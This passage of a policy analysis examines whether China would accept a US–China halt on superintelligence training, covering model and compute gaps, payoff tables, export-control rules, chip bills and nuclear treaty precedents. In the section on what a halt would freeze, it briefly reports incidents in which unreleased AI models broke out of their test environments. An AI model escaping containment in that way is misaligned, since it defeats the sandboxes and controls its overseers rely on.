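Zhipu followed in July, when Tang announced a "Touch High" plan in a letter to employees (TechNode, *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research*, 2026). At the end of August the company said its next major model, GLM-6.0, would aim at "self-evolution". By November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, while warning that it would create new risks for human oversight (Levi Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026). In June, Moonshot had told customers that it puts model research first and wants to take on the three leading American developers.

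Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most people believe. He called himself an outlier, but Thompson writes that confidence in the common view is weakening. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers expect human-level AI, but imagine it arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. If she is right, China's work on factory assembly robots is partly work toward AGI, and it would be hard for China to give up AGI while keeping the robots.

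There is now strong evidence that China's AI laboratories want to build AGI, but much less that the government, which would decide whether to sign a ban, shares that ambition. Still, Beijing lets these companies pursue AGI in public, and Zhou argues that whoever takes the initiative in AI will gain an early advantage in future international competition. A leader who believed this would see a halt as a serious loss, even if China's factories could keep their AI software.

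### What China would gain

China's main gain would be that the United States stopped too, so it could expect no American company to build a superintelligence while the agreement held. That is worth more to a country that thinks it would lose the race. Liang was pessimistic about Chinese resources, saying that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent 50 billion yuan.

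Companies would also save money. Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue of 954 million. Its sales have since grown quickly, reaching an annual rate of $1.6 billion in August, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) ("Zhipu's first-half revenue rises 400%"). A halt would eliminate much of the research spending, but also the reason many investors bought the shares. The state would save less, because the AI+ plan would still need data centres and China, as a Council member, would help pay for the inspectors.

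China would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, regardless of who would have caused it. Scher and colleagues add that a halt would reduce other dangers, including mass unemployment, and that governments might support it for those reasons alone. The lower risk of unemployment could appeal to a Communist Party worried about social order, though factories could still replace workers with the AI they already have.

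Analysts disagree about whether Beijing sees AI as a useful tool or wants general AI, and the simple game shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose Beijing sees AI as a useful tool, so that winning the race scores only 3, losing scores −3, and a mutual halt scores −2 because of forgone growth. Restraint can then hold if the risk of catastrophe is above about 5%, and at a 20% risk China needs to be only 13% confident that America will also stop. If Beijing wants general AI, the earlier example, with 10 for winning and −5 for a halt, fits better. The risk then has to exceed 14%, and at a 20% risk China needs to be 53% confident.

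## Whether a halt would preserve the American lead

Salib's claim that China will never accept permanent second place assumes that a halt would lock in the American lead. But the size of that lead varies by area. America is a few months ahead of China in models, has about five times as much computing power, and makes far more chips.

### The gap in December 2026

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best downloadable model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the American frontier. Raschka measures the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, matched the downloadable model's score on a broad index of benchmarks. Kimi scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude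 Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag changes quickly. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot began selling access in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points on a different index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open model appears.

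Other estimates put China further back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder to train for. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, puts Chinese laboratories six months to a year behind.

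The gap in hardware is much wider.

| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 3 months |
| Power capacity of all data centres | 56 GW | over 24 GW | about 2 times |
| AI compute (H100-equivalents) | about 14 million, at five companies | about 2.8 million, including chips rented abroad | about 5 times |
| One of the largest AI sites (H100-equivalents) | Colossus 2, about 1.1 million | Horinger, about 81,000 | about 14 times |
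| Compute produced by the main chip designer | Nvidia | Huawei | about 25 times |

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. The true capacity could be from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Their central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

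ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China as a whole has access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total includes about 900,000 from Chinese chipmakers, 460,000 that Chinese buyers imported legally, 450,000 that smugglers brought in, and just over a million that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese models reached nearly the same total, which is about 14% of the world's 20 million. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, or about five times China's share. That ratio is rough because some of the chips that China rents may belong to these five companies.

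China has enough buildings and electricity for more AI computing than it has, but it lacks good chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, find that its data centres have over two-fifths of the American power capacity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, should ease by 2028, but by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

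### What a halt would freeze

A common cap on training compute would remove most of the American advantage in new models. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, Colossus 2 could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 minutes and Horinger in three and a half hours, and neither could legally exceed it. American companies could do many more training runs below the cap, but Chinese inspectors could refuse all but the smallest.

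America would keep its advantage in running models. If both countries used all their chips to run the same AI agent, America could run about five copies for every Chinese one. That would matter for tasks where more copies get more done, such as searching software for flaws. However, this advantage could shrink during a halt, because the draft agreement would normally let China buy American chips.

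The draft lets states go on running existing models, so America would also keep any that its companies had not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Salib describes incidents in which powerful unreleased models broke out of their test environments at AI companies. If American companies' private models were six months ahead of their released ones, and Chinese companies had nothing better than Kimi, a halt on 3 December would have frozen a gap of nine months rather than three. Each side would also want to finish one more big training run before the cap took effect, and America could finish a bigger one because it has Colossus 2.

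China would find it hard to close the gap with the United States legally. Its companies could not train a new model anywhere near the frontier. They could train an existing model on the outputs of a better American one, but only within the draft's tight limits on upgrades.

The chips would matter most if the agreement collapsed. Colossus 2 could complete a training run a thousand times the size of the cap in about ten days, while Horinger would need nearly five months. An American planner might see this gap as insurance against Chinese cheating, but a Chinese planner would see that America could leave the agreement and win the race that followed.

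The claim that a halt would lock in the American lead is largely right about models and only partly right about chips. But freezing the gap would hurt China only if it would otherwise have closed.

### How the gap could grow without a halt

A three-month lag is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a model three months behind is 3.5 points behind. If AI begins to speed up its own development and progress triples to 42 points a year, the same lag is 10.5 points. Epoch AI's averages for 2026, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, suggest a pace of about 24 points a year.

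| Progress (points a year) | Gap at a 1-month lag | Gap at a 3-month lag | Gap at a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 24 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 42 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 21 |

If the pace of progress tripled, China would have to cut its lag from three months to one just to stay 3.5 points behind. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

The lag might also grow. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an older essay, estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. A fivefold advantage should then be worth more than three months, so Chinese companies are probably making up some of the difference in other ways. The essay attributes this to advances spreading quickly between the two countries, or to theft. If American companies kept their best models in-house and used them for AI research, Chinese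 companies would have less to copy.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute, measured by power, will rise from around 11% to around 15% by 2031. That would be a real gain, but China would still be far from parity with the United States.

### Expecting to win, or to lose

A trailing government that expects to overtake its rival would give up a future lead by accepting a halt, but one that expects to fall further behind would keep the gap from widening.

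The simple game gave each state an even chance of winning. Suppose instead that China puts its chance of winning at w if both states race and nobody loses control. Its average score from a mutual race is then (1 − q)(20w − 10) − 100q, where q is again the risk of catastrophe. The table compares this with a score of −5 for a mutual halt, which the earlier example gave to a state stuck in second place.

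| China's chance of winning (w) | Score if both race, at a 5% risk | Risk above which a halt is better than a mutual race |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10.7 | any |
| 40% | −6.9 | 3% |
| 50% | −5 | 5% |
| 60% | −3.1 | 7% |
| 80% | 0.7 | 10% |

A Chinese government that thought it had a 20% chance of winning a race to superintelligence should prefer a halt, even if it thought superintelligence was perfectly safe. If it put its chance at 80%, it should prefer a halt only if it thought the risk from superintelligence was above 10%.

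Even if China preferred a halt, it might not keep to it. A state that races alone cannot lose, so China would gain by racing secretly at any risk below the earlier 14% threshold, however badly it expected to do in an open race. Beijing might sign because it was pessimistic about the race, but inspectors would still have to make sure it complied.

McGuire writes that the United States and China both rank AI leadership above reducing AI's risks, and that China still believes it can surpass the United States. He argues that no trailing state has ever accepted limits on a critical strategic technology before concluding that it had lost the race. His main example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By then, McGuire argues, Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country could not afford to keep competing.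 McGuire therefore wants Washington to convince China that it cannot catch up, and only then to offer a deal.

This fits the table, but the steps that make China more willing to sign would make America less willing. If a mutual halt scores 0 for America, then at a 60% chance of winning, America should prefer the halt once the risk exceeds about 2%. At an 80% chance, the risk has to exceed nearly 6%. McGuire's historical rule also comes from weapons that mainly threatened the other side. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten its owner too, so a trailing state might accept limits earlier than the Soviet Union did, if its leaders believed in that danger.

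### "Unequal treaties"

China's leaders may reject a deal that locks them into second place even if the alternative is worse. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a more technologically advanced country. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports his view that the "unequal treaties" have left officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or leave it in the second tier.

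The phrase refers to agreements that foreign powers forced on China from the 1840s on. Under the Treaty of Nanjing, which ended the First Opium War in 1842, China ceded Hong Kong Island, opened five ports to British trade and paid an indemnity, while Britain made no comparable concessions.

On paper, a halt would bind both countries equally. A Chinese critic could reply that this would be unfair because the countries would start from unequal positions. A cap on new models would set a country back less if it already had the best ones, and American companies could download China's leading open models while keeping their own private.

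According to an essay in China-US Focus, Chinese diplomats tend to see trust as a condition for cooperating at all, whereas Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build it gradually. This is a further obstacle to winning Chinese trust through the treaty itself, though AI may be changing this, according to the essay, because its dangers would spread across borders.

Zhao's point is a reason to doubt that Beijing would accept a deal that looks like containment, but it does not show that Beijing would refuse every halt. The Economist reports that Chinese diplomats have raised the idea of "pausing" AI development, but it does not name them or give their terms. A pause has obvious appeal for China, as the country that is behind.

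### The opposite fear in Washington

Many Americans worry that a binding agreement might constrain their country's progress but not China's. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks but opposes binding commitments for this reason. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which specialises in defence, argues that Beijing uses all the tools of state power to give Chinese companies as large an advantage as possible. It says that China gains access to foreign markets where courts enforce treaties, while protecting its own.

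Some of this concern is about cheating, and would disappear if inspections worked. But a halt could help China even if both countries complied. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow", in which China accepts a lag of a year or two in models and tries to win by putting AI to work sooner in robots, factories and drones. If neither country could build better models, the competition would move to applications, where, according to the essay, China is most likely to dominate. The essay estimates that ordinary safety rules would add only 1% or 2% to training costs, reducing the American advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. A halt would remove nearly all of that advantage in training new models.

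A halt could preserve the American lead in models while erasing the lead in chips. China could stay behind in models, as Chinese strategists fear, but still buy more chips and overtake America in using AI, as Americans fear.

If each government thinks it has a 60% chance of winning without a halt, at least one is too optimistic, and both will ask too much in return for giving up the race. Some Americans want to race harder because the US lead is shrinking. A commentary from LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, argues instead that the two countries should race less if they are nearly level.

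### Making a halt more equal

The draft's equal ceilings limit future training but not existing models. The agreement could also limit which models a country may run, requiring it to put any model much more capable than the best public ones into storage under joint seal. That would remove the hidden part of the American lead and the models most likely to be dangerous. But American companies would have to reveal what they had, and inspectors would need a way to find undeclared models.

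Requiring equal chip stocks would be far more expensive. To match China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the five American companies would have to give up more than 11 million, worth about $350 billion at 2025 prices. No president is likely to agree to that. A fixed ratio would be cheaper, but the precedent is discouraging. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five of America's, and Japan renounced it twelve years after signing.

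It would be more practical to let China's chip stock grow while America's stood still. If China added three million H200s a year, each with about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, it would catch up in roughly four years. The Council could use its power to cap world chip output for this purpose, by giving China most of the new supply.

Tan suggests sharing benefits as a way to calm a race, and this could also compensate China for an American lead that neither side can remove. During a halt there would be no superintelligence whose benefits could be shared, but American companies could offer Chinese customers their best existing models at the same price as anyone else. America would give up little by doing this while the gap between the two countries' public models is about three months. However, access over the internet is easy to cut off, and the Chinese government, remembering the unequal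 treaties, may not want its factories to depend on it. Handing over the model weights would be more convincing, but America could never take them back.

Relief from export controls is probably the best remedy, because a halt would make such relief much less dangerous for America. In a race, it would be a major concession. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in one year would give China more compute than it could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection that freer chip sales would cut the American advantage in new compute from between 10 and 30 times to about two times. Under a halt, China could use the same chips to run models but not to train a frontier one. The agreement might still break down after China had received the chips, but America could reduce that risk by delivering them in stages, to monitored sites, as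 China met each of its obligations.

The two governments would still have to agree on which of them acts first. People familiar with the 2024 talks in Geneva told The Economist that Chinese officials there refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its controls on advanced chips.

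## How American policy affects China's willingness

In Geneva, Chinese officials treated the chip controls as a test of American intentions. The US government has since relaxed some controls and tightened others, and its leaders still describe AI as a race they mean to win. This makes it harder for them to credibly propose that both countries stop.

### Promising to win while offering to stop

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and asks agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and enforce export controls more strictly. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that losing in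 AI means "game over", and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

These statements do not rule out an agreement. MIRI's draft would give Washington a veto over the inspectorate, so it avoids part of what Kratsios objected to. Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, argues in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) that there are two races. He wants America to compete hard in ordinary uses of AI, from drug discovery to drone warfare, while making sure nobody builds superintelligence. A president could promise both dominance in ordinary AI and a ban on superintelligence without contradicting himself, though Trump's habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" would make the distinction hard to explain.

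Beijing would still have to judge whether America would keep to a halt. In the simple game, with a 20% risk of catastrophe and a halt that leaves China in second place, Beijing needs to be 53% confident of this to sign. Suppose it starts out 60% confident, but the American president then gives a speech promising dominance. If a president who meant to keep the agreement would give that speech 60% of the time, and one who meant to break it 95% of the time, Beijing's confidence drops to 49% and it refuses. But if a president who meant to keep it would give the speech 90% of the time, because American voters expect it, Beijing's confidence drops only to 59%, so it still signs.

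The damage from American speeches depends on whether Chinese officials take them as a plan or as campaign slogans. Those officials have more reason to study Washington's actions than its speeches, since export controls cost American companies money and speeches cost almost nothing.

### "Any form of robust regulation"

On 19 November 2026, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit there that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and that he would not allow anything to "control and stifle" the technology. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he did not announce any new action or name a rule he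 wanted to withdraw. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but also urged the region's governments to adopt it more widely.

Taken literally, Trump's words rule out joining the draft agreement, which requires each member to set up or empower an agency to police its own AI companies. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how a president who opposes regulating American AI companies would shut down their largest training runs.

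Earlier that month, however, Trump had told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. This is hard to reconcile with his other remark. It leaves more room for a treaty than for strict domestic regulation, since a halt that also bound China might meet his condition, while rules that bound only American companies would not. Even so, by accepting limits only while the United States stays ahead, Trump is confirming Chinese strategists' fears about being in second place.

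### Renting chips abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but companies that cannot buy the chips can often rent them. According to ChinaTalk's figures, China gets more than a third of its compute by renting from data centres abroad. In mid-November, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced a rule against this. The agency says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries.

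According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other places the rule names. This applies wherever the data centre is, and it includes compute provided to foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is Chinese.

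"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres that operate as one are counted together. Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

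The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. And it repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

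Under the draft agreement's assumptions about chip speed, 760 H100s could reach the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. A training run as large as the one for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 would take them between three and a half and six months. The American rule is therefore looser than MIRI's ban for a Chinese company that needs few chips, and it does not restrict American companies, which could rent any number of the same chips in the same Malaysian building.

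The rule's stated purpose makes this worse for anyone proposing a treaty. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's aim of hindering companies from "countries of concern" that use American chips "to train advanced SI models". A treaty would also limit the training of advanced models, though for safety. A Chinese official who had read the rule might well see the treaty as the same policy with a more respectable justification.

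According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. That probably does not help, because Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also proposed the AI incident alert system to China.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress wants to go further. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes what the three bills would do.

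| Bill | Main effects |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months; targets remote access by Chinese companies; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking where exported advanced AI chips are, or for monitoring stocks of them |
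| MATCH Act | Restricts sales of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and requires American permission to service restricted machines in China; gives allies 150 days to align their own controls |

The Chip Security Act could help both sides, because a halt would require some way of knowing where the chips are. The AI Overwatch Act would be an obstacle, because the draft agreement presumes that members may buy each other's AI chips, and the Act would restrict those sales by statute. A president can relax a regulation but cannot repeal a statute. If the bill became law in December 2026, no American negotiator could promise China a Blackwell chip before the middle of 2028 without going back to Congress.

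The administration has been less strict than Congress. It has allowed Nvidia to apply for licences to sell H200s in China, although Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling them. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies, while the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian firms. Chinese officials can use this record to support almost any view of American intentions.

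### Restrictions and summits

Several of these measures came close to meetings between Trump and Xi.

| Date | Chip restrictions | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | | Trump visits Beijing, and the two governments agree to talk about AI |
| 14 July | Reports that the three bills will join the Senate's defence bill | |
| 23–25 September | Senate Democrats press Trump over his dealings with Xi | Xi visits Washington |
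| 12 November | House Speaker Mike Johnson says there is growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China | |
| 15–16 November | Commerce Department announces the rule on overseas data centres | |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 3 December | The three bills clear their last committee obstacle | |
| Mid-December | | Trump and Xi due to meet in Miami |
| 10 January 2027 | | Trade truce expires |
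| 17 February 2027 | Licence deadline for existing data centres | |

A scandal in America probably prompted the rule that took effect on the day of a summit, though a Chinese official might see the rule as a deliberate insult. Business Standard reports that the Commerce Department issued it amid the blowback from the scandal. Speaker Johnson's remark, in CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), also came after the scandal.

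The new chip curbs did not stop Trump and Xi from talking. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting, with a brief hug at the airport. However, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the curbs among the things that could test the détente.

### Do restrictions harden China or make it bargain?

One theory is that the restrictions convince China that any limit on AI is really a limit on China. The Chinese embassy's response to the three bills fits this theory. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, told America to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, and to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

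Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner argue in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that if Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to the Party's survival, they might cut corners on safety, merge their AI companies into a national champion, or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. Brundage and Werner argue that reassurance would give Chinese leaders room to be careful. In April 2025, they thought Beijing did not yet see American AI this way, and they wanted Washington to act before it did.

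The other theory is that America's lead and its control of chips would make China bargain. Amodei, its best-known supporter, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies use chip restrictions to gain a clear advantage and then offer to share the benefits of AI, until their adversaries found it better to accept than to keep competing. McGuire similarly advises persuading China that it cannot catch up, and only then offering a deal. Hausenloy adds a threat, as he thinks Washington could prevent China from building superintelligence by tracking its data centres and, if necessary, launching cyberattacks on them.

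The simple game can represent both theories because restrictions affect two of its numbers. They lower China's chance of winning a race, which makes a halt more attractive, but they may also lower China's confidence that America would keep its word. The table again assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe and a payoff of −5 for China from a halt.

| China's chance of winning if both race | Confidence China needs that America will hold back |
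|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 48% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 20% | 31% |

If American restrictions cut China's chance of winning from 50% to 30%, the confidence China needs in America to join a ban falls by 12 percentage points. The restrictions therefore make China more willing to join if they reduce its actual confidence in America by less than 12 points, and less willing if they reduce it by more. They also raise the confidence America needs in China, from 40% to 48% if America's own chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%.

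Brundage and Werner doubt that the leverage will last. They accept that export controls have slowed China down, but think they only delay its development of very powerful AI, because China has the engineers and will eventually get the chips. They also expect each tenfold increase in compute to produce less than a tenfold improvement, which would make a lead in chips less useful over time. This is a good argument against a permanent American monopoly, but it matters less if superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, and a delay of that length might be enough for negotiations.

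A more serious weakness is that leverage works only if the other side can gain something by conceding. The United States has not told China which limits on AI would earn it which chips, and export controls were not on the agenda when the two governments discussed AI in New York. For now, the controls make China trust the United States less without giving it anything to bargain for.

### What would settle the dispute

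The record so far is consistent with both theories. When Chinese officials in Geneva refused to discuss safety until the US lifted its chip controls, they may have been too suspicious to talk, or they may have wanted the chips badly enough to make concessions for them later. In 2026 China joined talks with the main controls still in force, which is evidence against the idea that restrictions make dialogue impossible. But by then Trump had allowed H200 sales, so China could equally have joined in return for looser controls.

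The trade truce of November 2025 offers a clearer precedent. Washington suspended a rule extending export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended new export controls on rare earths. Chinese leaders will evidently bargain over export controls, but in this case they gave up controls they had only just created, and they made no concessions on AI development.

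The best test of whether chip export controls give Washington leverage would be to offer Beijing a fixed number of chips in return for advance notice of large Chinese training runs, and to give the same notice of American ones. If Beijing negotiated over the number, the controls would be working as leverage. If it refused however many chips were offered, that would suggest either that it distrusted America too much to make a deal or that it did not want limits. Washington could find out which by delivering some of the chips first.

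The next few months will provide a cruder test. If restrictions give America leverage, passing the defence bill and cutting off rented chips at the February deadline would probably lead China to make more specific proposals on AI. If restrictions mainly harden China's position, Beijing would probably let the AI dialogue lapse while continuing to talk about farm goods and tariffs. It would also be evidence against leverage if China spent much more on its own chips and stopped asking for American ones.

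### Could Trump make a deal?

Some people who want an agreement think Trump is well placed to reach one. Hausenloy points to Trump's preference for direct negotiation, worry about nuclear-scale threats and wish for a Nobel Peace Prize. Brundage and Werner note that in his first term Trump made deals based more on shared interests than on shared values. A president who cares less about spreading a liberal order may have fewer disputes with Beijing. Brundage and Werner also cite Trump's January 2025 remark about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understands the risk of losing control of AI.

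Both essays date from 2025, before Trump had met Xi three times in a year and agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. Those meetings show that he can reach agreements with Xi, though the ones on AI have been modest. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), written before the September summit, also advises against counting the two leaders out. That advice still seems about right. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both governments may prefer to start with something easy and build trust.

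Trump would also need Congress, where his opponents are attacking him for being too soft on China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing him over his dealings with Xi during the Washington visit. One of them, Elizabeth Warren, supports all three chip bills. A formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. Trump could sign an executive agreement without that vote, but Chinese leaders would know that his successor could drop it just as easily.

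Voters might be easier to persuade. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. But Americans also tend to support restricting chip sales to China. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports a Reagan Institute survey from December in which 57% supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36% opposed them. Asked about priorities, 64% chose preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, and 24% chose letting American firms sell abroad.

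A U.S. president could probably win support for slowing AI down together with China, but would find it harder to defend giving China access to Nvidia chips in exchange for its signature. Beijing has asked for that concession more often than any other.

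## What nuclear arms control shows about when rivals join

The Soviet Union and China have both faced American-backed proposals to limit nuclear weapons, and they refused some and signed others. Four of their decisions, made between 1946 and 1996, suggest what a rival wants before it will join, and China is now weighing a fifth decision.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mining onward, and would inspect the rest. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the authority was working.

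When Bernard Baruch proposed that controls come before the United States gave up its bombs, it had about nine and the Soviet Union had none. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then settle the controls. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. Even after scrapping them, the United States would have known how to build more.

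On 1 July, while the plan was still under discussion, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted in December, and the plan failed. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he may have been determined to have one whatever America offered.

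### Missiles and missile defences, 1972

In 1967 President Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin refused. The Soviet Union then had far fewer long-range missiles than America. By late 1969 it had about as many land-based missiles, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began that November.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at roughly 1,700 for America and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. America accepted the lower number because it had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile. The freeze did not cover warheads, so both countries went on adding them.

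Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors. As for motive, Chatham House's *The US and Russia* says leaders in both countries had recognised that unlimited competition could ruin them economically and make accidental escalation more likely.

### China joins two treaties, 1992 and 1996

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, though they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, in return for help with civil nuclear power.

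China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty counted it among the five recognized nuclear powers. It still denounced the treaty as a superpower plot to preserve a nuclear monopoly, and stayed out for 24 years. It joined in March 1992, when it had a working arsenal and wanted to end its isolation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. France, the other holdout among the five, joined the same year. China had to promise not to help other countries get the bomb, but gave up none of its own weapons. Its foreign ministry now calls the treaty the cornerstone of the non-proliferation system, according to Xinhua's *NPT remains cornerstone of international non-proliferation and nuclear disarmament regime* (2026).

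The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. China signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, eight weeks after the last of its roughly 45 tests. America had carried out more than a thousand. China agreed to stop testing only after finishing the tests it most wanted.

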